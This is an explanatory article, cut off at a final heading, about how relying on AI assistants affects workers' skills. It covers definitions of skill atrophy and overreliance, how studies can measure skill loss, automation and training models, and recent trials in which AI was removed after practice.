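# Relying on AI at Work: Cognitive Offloading, Skill Loss, and How Employers Test for Independent Reasoning

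## Cognitive offloading, skill loss and how each is measured

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI assistant, to reduce the mental work a task demands. People have long done this, but AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have greatly widened what people can offload. Knowledge work, which mainly produces analysis, judgement, writing, design or code, used to consist largely of steps that no tool could do, and an assistant can now do many of them in seconds. Researchers want to know whether people who hand over those steps keep the skills involved. Employers face a similar question when they try to find out what a job applicant can do without AI.

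Suppose a bank analyst spent six years writing credit reports on retail chains, judging whether each company could repay a loan. For the past year, an AI assistant has drafted every report, and she reads the draft, changes some wording and signs it. Several things can go wrong for her, and people tend to call them all "deskilling", which hides how little they have in common.

She used to read a few pages of accounts and spot a chain whose profits were rising while its cash ran out. Now she does that perhaps twice a year. If the ability fades, she has suffered skill atrophy, the loss of an existing skill through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how each act of delegation can be reasonable, even efficient, while many of them together erode the skill. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) stress in *Brainrot* that the loss is gradual and partial, so she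 won't suddenly find that she can't read a balance sheet.

In the spring the bank adds insurers to her list. She has never analysed one, and the assistant drafts those reports from the first day. A year later she still can't judge an insurer's reserves on her own. This is failed skill formation, which means not acquiring a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. It differs from skill loss because she never had the skill. The review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls this "upskilling inhibition", and Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls it "never-skilling". Her seniority does not prevent it. Greengrass argues that an experienced doctor facing an unfamiliar kind of case is a novice again, and may rely on the AI most in those cases, a plausible idea that still needs testing.

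Then one day the draft takes a debt figure from the wrong year's accounts. The right figure is in a file open on her other screen, and she knows where to look, but she signs. This is overreliance, which means accepting AI output that the person could and should have rejected. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as something a person does on a particular occasion, unlike trust (an attitude) or dependence (a pattern over months). They also count handing over a decision that one should have kept as overreliance. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up.

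Removing the assistant helps to tell these harms apart. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, note that a bias towards the machine's answer ends when the machine is gone, while a missing skill stays missing and may only then be discovered. They also suspect that the person will be slow to notice the problem. Someone who stops doing a task altogether knows she is out of practice, but the analyst still produces a good report every week.

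### An old habit, and often a useful one

The usual source for the term is a review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), which defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Their examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert adds the written shopping list, which replaces memorising groceries, a skill few people miss.

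Both sides of the argument about AI often cite the calculator. When calculators reached schools in the 1960s, critics feared that pupils would become worse at arithmetic and less diligent. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), those fears were unfounded because schools protected the core skills and shifted their emphasis towards harder reasoning. But the comparison with AI may not hold. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that losing some speed at mental arithmetic worries people little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable across the tasks people give them, and the skills at stake (reasoning, writing, judgement) are the ones a person needs to notice the tool's errors. The concern about reliability weakens as models improve, but people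 still need judgement as long as they have to answer for the result.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. This distinction is more useful than the one between old and new tools. The analyst loses nothing she needs when the assistant formats her tables, but if it decides which figures matter, she loses the practice that made her good at the job.

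### Performance with the tool and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without AI. Suppose the bank marks reports out of 100, and the analyst's reports score 80 with the assistant's help. Alone, she might score 75 or 40. If the assistant produces an 80-point draft for anyone who asks, her assisted mark is 80 in either case, so the bank can't use it to judge her own ability.

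Performance with an AI tool and the skill a person retains can move in opposite directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws on an older finding from research on learning that the effort of retrieving, checking and correcting often makes learning last. A tool that removes this effort can therefore improve a person's work today but weaken the skill they retain. It can also teach, if it explains well and the person follows the explanation. A score earned with the tool is consistent with either outcome, as Gan and Gan (2026) also point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

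Suppose the analyst scores 80 with the assistant and 60 with it switched off. The 20-point gap is how much the assistant adds to her score today. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing people who check claims with AI, calls this gap the Tool-Removal Cost. He warns that, despite the name, it does not measure skill loss. The analyst has lost no skill if she also scored 60 before she ever had an assistant.

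### What a study needs to show skill loss

Fan writes K₀ for a person's unaided ability at the start and K₁ for unaided ability after a period of use. The quantity of interest is the change:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Suppose the analyst scored 75 before the assistant arrived and 60 a year later, so her ΔK is −15. Suppose also that colleagues in another office, who never had the assistant, went from 75 to 70 over the same year, perhaps because the second test was harder. The part of her change that the assistant might explain is then (60 − 75) − (70 − 75), or −10. The numbers are invented, but the subtraction shows why a convincing study needs five things, not just a record of what happens when the tool is switched off.

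1. A baseline. Researchers have to test people unaided before the AI arrives, or K₀ is a guess.
2. A comparison group that does without the AI, preferably one formed by random assignment. Otherwise anything else that changed over the period is a rival explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this about a before-and-after study of colonoscopies in Poland, where trends over time, a different mix of patients or the season could have moved the results.
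3. Removal of the tool and of anything equivalent, such as a second chatbot on a phone, while ordinary resources stay the same for everyone.
4. A new task, because on a familiar one people may simply remember the answer. It also has to be comparable in difficulty. Fan looked at data on 181 university students who did much better on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it, and declined to blame the AI, since the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.
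5. A delay. Trattner suggests 7 to 14 days as an example, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use at work. In the experiment *Borrowed or kept?*, the unaided test came twenty minutes after a single writing session, which can reveal an immediate effect but not a lasting one. Riva and colleagues add that a drop straight after withdrawal may reflect motivation, or the jolt of changed conditions.

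Trattner recommends comparing people who practise with AI against two groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. The "Epistemic Transfer Effect" is average accuracy on a delayed test after practice with AI, minus average accuracy after the comparison activity. In Trattner's made-up example, people get 70% right after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after the unrelated activity. The effect is therefore zero against the first group and +10 percentage points against the second. A study would need both groups to show that the AI users learned something, but no more than they would have by practising without AI.

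If AI users did worse than the group that practised alone, it would mean they had improved less than they would have with practice, not necessarily that their skills had declined. A small study that finds no statistically significant difference has not shown that the AI is harmless. To show that, as Trattner explains, researchers must say in advance how small a difference they would treat as negligible, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

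### Which design can detect which harm

Few studies meet the whole checklist, and studies of overreliance don't need to. The table lists common study designs and the harms each can detect.

| Design | Skill atrophy | Failed skill formation | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records and marks for AI-assisted work | No | No | Only if someone checks the accepted output for errors |
| Beginners learn a task with or without AI, then take an unaided test | No, as they had no skill to lose | Yes | No |
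| Experienced workers take unaided tests before and after AI arrives, with no comparison group | A warning sign, with rival explanations open | No | No |
| The same, with a comparison group, new tasks and a delay | Yes | Only if some tasks are ones the workers were still learning | No |
| Researchers plant errors in the AI's output while people use it | No | No | Yes, if the people could have caught the errors alone |
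| Surveys and interviews | Beliefs about it | Beliefs about it | Beliefs about it |

A test of over-reliance needs planted errors, because participants cannot over-rely on an assistant that is always right in the laboratory. When the analyst passes a wrong figure for an insurer, she may have trusted the draft too much, or she may not know enough about insurers to see the mistake. Only an unaided test on similar material can distinguish between these explanations.

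A single unaided test may similarly fail to distinguish an analyst who has forgotten how to read reserves from one who never learned. Greengrass proposes measuring how fast each improves afterwards, because memory research has found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. Nobody has yet confirmed that this works for skills lost to AI. Greengrass also describes a harm called "mis-skilling", in which a person absorbs the AI's mistakes. If the assistant kept treating an insurer's premiums as profit, the analyst might start doing so herself. Detecting this takes another test, in which researchers expose people to a known error and later see whether they reproduce it unaided.

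### The stock–formation gap

Most data on AI use comes from the companies that run the assistants, which can classify millions of conversations by task and style of use. Fan argues that these records mostly capture people using skills they already have (the "stock") and can't show whether anyone is acquiring new ones ("formation"). Controlled experiments do measure formation, but only with a few dozen to about a thousand people, mostly students and novices. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap.

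To illustrate whose AI use the large datasets record, Fan combined public usage data from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, with the educational requirements of 670 American occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12 to 13% in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or more, and below 1% in those that require little preparation. Because these are averages for occupations, we can't tell from them whether a given user is an expert at work or a professional learning something new. In such a record, the analyst's insurance reports would look like the productive work of a skilled person.

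Fan claims only that existing measurements couldn't detect whether AI is eroding skills across the population, not that it is. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to later unaided tests. Fan expects smaller effects in ordinary use than in experiments, so the study would need thousands of participants.

### Why employers care

Now suppose the analyst applies to another bank. The bank can't observe her ability directly, so it looks for a signal, which is something it can observe that gives information about that ability. It might send her a take-home test, a work task that a job candidate completes without an interviewer present. She gets a set of accounts on Friday and returns a memo on Monday. If an AI assistant wrote the memo, the bank has measured her assisted performance, even if it meant to measure something else.

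The bank may have meant to test either the candidate's unaided ability or her ability to direct an AI tool, which includes giving it the right material and catching its mistakes. A candidate can be good at one and poor at the other, and the better one to test depends on the job. The standard check is predictive validity, which is how strongly scores on a hiring test correlate with later job performance. A bank that forbids AI in its test and tries to enforce the rule also risks false positives, where it wrongly judges that a candidate secretly used AI.

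Riva and colleagues recommend that organisations measure unassisted competence alongside assisted output, but to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals, which is what hiring does. The bank's task is still easier than the researchers' in one respect, because it needs to know what the analyst can do now, not whether she lost a skill or never had it.

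## What theory predicts about practice, skill and checking

Engineers knew about the analyst's situation, supervising a machine that does her old job, long before AI assistants existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it among operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But operators learned to run the plant by running it, and they lose that practice once the machine does the routine work. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

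An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After enough time spent only watching, the expert may handle the controls like a beginner, and he will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own last correction. His knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing what happens. In 1983, some people already worried that automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same skills.

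Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that people can't keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them log the readings doesn't help much, since they can copy a number without noticing what it is. Even an attentive operator has to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, although the owners installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The analyst can check a debt figure against the accounts, but if the assistant weighs forty indicators better than she can, she can only judge whether its conclusion looks reasonable.

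Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control each shift, or time on a simulator, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because operators get the least practice on them during normal work. Some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

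### What happens to skills that people stop using

Bainbridge argued from examples and did not measure decline. Later research, which Gan and Gan summarise, mostly supports the argument, though physical skills seem to hold up better than mental ones. Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that unused skills decay, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues (2014), airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. These findings are a concern for knowledge work, which is nearly all mental.

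Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Pilots who fly a lot by hand may also differ in other ways, so the study can't prove that practice caused the better performance, but it gives little support to the idea that a long career protects a skill.

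Some regulators require workers to keep practising. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. Compliance with voluntary measures is harder to check. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

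### A simple model of decay and practice

A short formula captures most of the argument:

next month's skill = (1 − decay rate) × this month's skill + gain from practice

Suppose the analyst starts with a skill of 100, loses 5% of her skill each month, and regains 5 points a month if she practises fully, so she stays at 100. She then starts using the assistant, and her practice falls to 30% of its former level, so she regains only 1.5 points a month. After one month she is at 96.5, a drop nobody would notice. After a year she is at about 68. Her skill tends towards 30, where the 5% monthly loss equals the 1.5 points she regains.

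All these numbers are invented, but for any decay rate, the long-run skill level is the monthly gain divided by the decay rate, regardless of starting skill. A newcomer who starts with no skill and gets 30% practice rises to the same long-run level as the veteran.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, 30% practice | 100 | 68 | 50 | 30 |
| Newcomer, 30% practice | 0 | 14 | 21 | 30 |
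| Newcomer, full practice | 0 | 46 | 71 | 100 |

In this model, experience only delays the decline. The bank's veterans would look far better than its newcomers for the first couple of years, so the bank might wrongly conclude that experience protects people.

The model gives an hour on a routine report the same weight as an hour on a difficult one, and it leaves out the evidence that people relearn old skills faster than they learn new ones. It also assumes that the analyst learns nothing from reading the assistant's drafts. If reviewing a draft were worth half as much practice as writing one, her effective practice would be 65% and her skill would settle at 65 instead of 30.

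*The Institutional Window* (2026) shows how much depends on that last assumption. In its basic model, workers learn only from cases in which the AI fails, and their skill erodes on the cases they leave to the machine. The smallest share of cases they must work on to keep their skill constant is

γ / (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate of erosion, φ the rate of learning and π the AI's failure rate. If erosion and learning are equally fast, an AI that fails 10% of the time requires people to stay engaged in 91% of cases, and one that fails 5% of the time requires 95%. The paper calls this the "reliability paradox". But it also considers a version in which people learn from actively checking correct output. If they learned as much from that as from failures, the required share in this example would drop to 50%, however reliable the AI became. Whether checking a correct answer teaches anything is something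 an experiment could find out.

The direction of the long-run effect is uncertain. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, both of which AI can improve or weaken. They call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

### When a better AI lets more errors through

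While the assistant is working, the bank cares about the errors that reach its loan committee:

undetected errors = AI error rate × share of errors the human misses

Suppose the assistant gets 10% of figures wrong and the analyst misses 20% of those errors. Then 2% of the figures in the signed report are wrong. A new version gets only 5% wrong, but she has grown used to good drafts and now misses half of the errors. The share of wrong figures in the report rises to 2.5%, even though the assistant makes half as many errors as before.

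The result reverses if she stays a little more careful. When the AI's error rate halves, her miss rate can double before the bank is worse off, so her break-even miss rate here is 40%. If she misses half of all errors, the AI's error rate has to fall below 4% for the bank to be better off than before. Once it is below 2%, she could sign everything unread and the reports would still contain fewer errors than they used to. As AI improves, more tasks will pass that point. However, the formula counts every error as equally harmful and ignores correct figures that she changes by mistake.

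Her miss rate could rise because she has lost skill or because she has stopped trying, and there are good reasons to stop. Suppose the bank pays her a bonus for every correct figure. Careful checking earns her more only when the assistant is wrong, so if its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the bank must pay ten times the bonus to get the same care. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that pays only for measured accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They generalise a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents to managers as the "human-AI contracting paradox".

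Yin and colleagues propose adding known errors to a small share of tasks and paying people for catching them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer adds, not on how many the AI makes. Bainbridge considered something similar for industrial plants and advised against it, because operators would stop trusting a system with deliberate failures. A bank could at least tell its analysts about the added errors. Yin and colleagues' proposal already assumes that workers know how common these errors are.

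Less checking isn't always a mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises what the two achieve together, because she spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. A better AI makes the joint result worse only if she overrates it, and then only within a certain range. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker stop checking delegated work altogether.

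All of this applies while the AI is working. Gan and Gan simulate what happens when an automated checker fails and people have to find the errors alone. An organisation with a modest checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, the organisation detects 99.3% while it works, but stops paying for routine practice and detects only 21.5% when it first fails. The organisation doesn't drop practice out of carelessness, since in this example it bears the full cost of every missed error and practice still isn't worth paying for. After ten periods, its people have relearned enough to narrow the gap between the two arrangements to 6 percentage points, so most of the danger comes early in an interruption.

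A promise to retrain staff doesn't make up for the ability they lose before the training takes effect. If staff lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation must start with about 1.37 times the ability it needs, since 1.37 × 0.9³ is about 1.

### Who gains and who pays

Economists have several reasons for thinking the bank may not prevent skill loss, even if that loss eventually hurts it. In 1962 Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for training that is useful everywhere, since the worker can take it to a rival. The bank gets faster reports as soon as the assistant arrives, but if the analyst's judgement fades, part of the loss falls on her and part on her next employer.

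Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model this choice over two periods in *Managing the Human Fallback*. In their model, workers are less productive than the AI when it functions, so involving them reduces output now but builds skill for when it fails. If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave and firms can't outbid each other on pay, a firm may instead attract strong workers by offering work they can learn from. Becker's prediction that mobility discourages training still holds if workers care little about what they learn on the job, but it can fail if they care a lot.

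Managers may also see the loss coming and accept it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses how heavily a worker uses AI, trading productivity today against skill later. In the trap, the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), this happens when the decision-maker has a shorter horizon than the worker or ignores the skill's value to the worker. That paper extends the idea to whole organisations, where managers can see the wages they save but don't record the loss of adaptability.

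Young workers have an additional problem, because many of them do dull work in exchange for training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of law firms that bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer in return for being taught. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, assume that trainees can't pay up front and can't credibly promise to pay later. AI then removes the simple work, but it may also make fully trained people more productive. Training is certain to stay at least as profitable as before if a graduate produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who barely outperforms the AI. If that novice's work is worth $100,000 a year, the graduate's has to be worth about $272,000. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and further progress in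 AI could end it. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions possible solutions, such as government loans, or contracts in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for a time after they qualify.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which novices acquire the skill of whichever expert they work beside. Automation lets the best experts manage with fewer novices, so some novices learn from weaker experts and later have less to teach. Output rises at first and then grows more slowly, even if every novice still has a job, so counting entry-level jobs could miss the damage. The outcome reverses if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, though nobody has yet tracked where the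 displaced juniors went.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a whole community rather than one workplace. They assume that a person who studies a problem learns about her own case and adds a little to the general knowledge that everybody uses. If AI gives her good advice about her own case, she studies less. This is rational for her because her decision is as good or better, but she adds less to general knowledge. In the model, if people cut their effort sharply in response and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero.

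That extreme result depends on strong assumptions. In a version of the model where AI generates useful new data without human effort, some general knowledge survives. The basic model applies less as AI systems discover more by themselves. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, and argues that adding an older generation living alongside the young would change the main results.

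Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, suggests that people who come to rely on AI may find it hard to go back to working without it. In this model, people copy successful colleagues, practice raises skill and reliance on AI erodes it. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a group of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, the group in one example returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. Anyone who stops using AI before then starts out nearly unskilled and usually goes back to it before regaining the skill. A period of cheap AI could therefore leave a profession dependent on it after prices go back up. The model assumes that experts and novices get equally good results with AI, which is doubtful for work like the analyst's.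 *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also warns against looking only at average skill, because people who keep working unaided can become much more skilled than those who don't.

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher's choice without including an employer. She knows that working unaided would build skill, but finds it hard to resist the quick result that AI offers. She may give in and learn nothing. But AI can also lead her to learn, because staying unskilled when AI is available means facing a stronger temptation every day, and a patient person may prefer to acquire the skill and escape it. The model assumes that she learns nothing while using AI, so it leaves out any teaching the AI might do.

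### The case for letting skills go

All these models treat the skill in a person's head as what is worth keeping, which some philosophers would dispute. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of someone's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memory. On their view, the notebook holds some of his beliefs. By the same reasoning, testing the analyst without her AI assistant is like testing Otto without his notebook, and shows little about how well she does her job.

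But Clark and Chalmers attached conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, whereas the analyst may lose access to her AI assistant in an outage or at a job interview. Otto also trusts his notes automatically, which is fairly safe because he wrote them himself, but an analyst who automatically trusts an AI draft will approve its mistakes.

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept much of the extended-mind view. They point out that writing, numerals and computers often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work without making them worse at thinking. But they think AI differs from those tools because it takes over some of the judgement people used to exercise when using them. They worry about unplanned delegation, but don't regard losing a skill as harmful in itself.

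A tool can also work as scaffolding, supporting a learner while she builds her own ability. In the decay model, if the assistant's explanations doubled what the analyst learned from each case she worked on, 30% practice would hold her skill at 60 instead of 30. She would still be below her old level, but she would have much more time for other things.

Some skills should be allowed to fade, much as people accepted becoming slower at mental arithmetic once they had calculators. A skill is worth keeping if someone needs it to catch the tool's errors, to carry on when the tool is unavailable, or to learn something harder. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve of human skill can be small or zero where a second, independent check exists or where the decision can safely wait. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants: if shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic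 rather than depend on an operator. A bank can usually postpone a loan until its AI assistant is working again, so it needs a smaller reserve than an airline, whose pilots still have to land the plane when the automation fails.

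## Experiments that take the AI away after short use

The models in the previous section require an assumption about how much a person learns from an answer that an AI gives her. Researchers can measure this, at least over short periods, by having some people practise with an assistant and others without one, then testing everyone unaided. Recent trials have produced conflicting results, partly because their designs differ.

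### Losses once the assistant is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people tried 15 fraction problems, starting with one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 and working up to three-step ones. For the first 12, the researchers randomly assigned 191 people to have GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?" The other 163 worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same three test problems unaided. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how well they did.

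People who had practised with the AI solved an average of 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for those who had practised alone. They also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%). There was no penalty for a wrong guess, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

A flaw in the design may have inflated these gaps. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept similar people. If everyone who was dropped had scored zero on the test, both groups would have averaged about 0.55 and the difference would have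 disappeared. That assumption is extreme, but the first trial can't rule it out.

Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem and designed a second trial, with 667 people, to fix it. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This time they lost similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared when the AI group lost its assistant. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, though it was still larger than chance would easily produce. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could well have been due to chance.

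The second trial is the most reliable, and it found a small loss. That loss may partly reflect the control group's memory, because one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already come up in practice, where they had worked it out themselves.

The third trial tested reading instead of fractions. The 201 participants answered questions in the style of an American college entrance exam, comparing pairs of short texts and choosing how one author would respond to the other. After five practice questions, with or without AI, they answered three unaided. The AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Skips included any answer given in under five seconds. The researchers excluded slightly more people from the AI group this time, but the gap remained when they also removed that group's two lowest scorers.

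Most of these adults were practising things they had learned at school. Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new at work in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Their 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and a random half also had a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

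The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a post by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI didn't save a significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI got more practice dealing with errors. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and developers had to work out what had gone wrong before they could continue. The gap is a problem for companies that want developers to check AI-written code, because checking depends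 on the same skill.

In a larger trial at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand pupils. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 working paper, describes sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. GPT Base behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints that teachers had designed and withheld direct answers. The published version, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), reports that GPT Base raised marks on practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. The pupils later sat an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had never had AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same.

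For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used EEG to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to a summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, people who wrote with ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also remembered less of their essays, felt less ownership of them, and still showed some effects when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

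The name implies more than the study can support. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting of results and a lack of transparency, and they doubt that others could reproduce the analyses. People also naturally do less mental work and remember less of the text when a chatbot is writing their essay, so only the later unaided writing bears on lasting harm. A sample of 54 people is a weak basis for conclusions about such harm.

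### Trials that found no harm, or a gain

Another essay experiment, with about four times as many people, had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of that half did. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, 205 of the students came back and, without advance warning, took a longer test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without AI.

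On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. That difference, 0.28 standard deviations, would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) above the control group's 50.0%, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. These later results are encouraging but far from certain, because gaps this large would occur by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100 if AI access made no difference.

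The first test's result is less reliable because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules. When Contractor and Reyes removed everyone who later admitted doing so, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Proctors saw no violations in the second session and no student reported any, so cheating is less likely to have distorted the delayed result, though it is less precise. That result also fits poorly with the idea of "cognitive debt", since the students who had used AI wrote at least as well on their own a week later.

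This trial is not an outlier among studies of students either. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised trials that tested students without AI, and found that those who had previously used it scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average than those who had not. The Turkish result for GPT Base is the lowest of the 24 estimates in that pool. The average may be too high, because the three largest gains come from trials with fewer than 200 students each. Fan also cites a separate analysis of AI in mathematics teaching that found signs of substantial publication bias, so disappointing results had probably gone unpublished. The pool also mixes ordinary chatbots with specially built tutors and leaves out working professionals.

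The largest trial of working adults covered here comes from Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss about trouble at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to diagnose the problem from a short report and reply with a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. It raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among more educated ones, closing three-quarters of the gap between the two groups.

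Immediately afterwards, all participants had to state the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among more educated participants, AI users scored only 0.07 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the questions were about the case participants had just worked on. Someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it a minute later, and the whole gain came from the question about the root cause. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the gain "carry over" and avoid the word "learning". The trial is evidence against the idea that people who use AI take nothing in, but it didn't test whether they would be better at diagnosing another struggling cafeteria. About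 13% of the control group also seem to have used AI against the rules, which would have made any real difference between the groups, in either direction, look smaller.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

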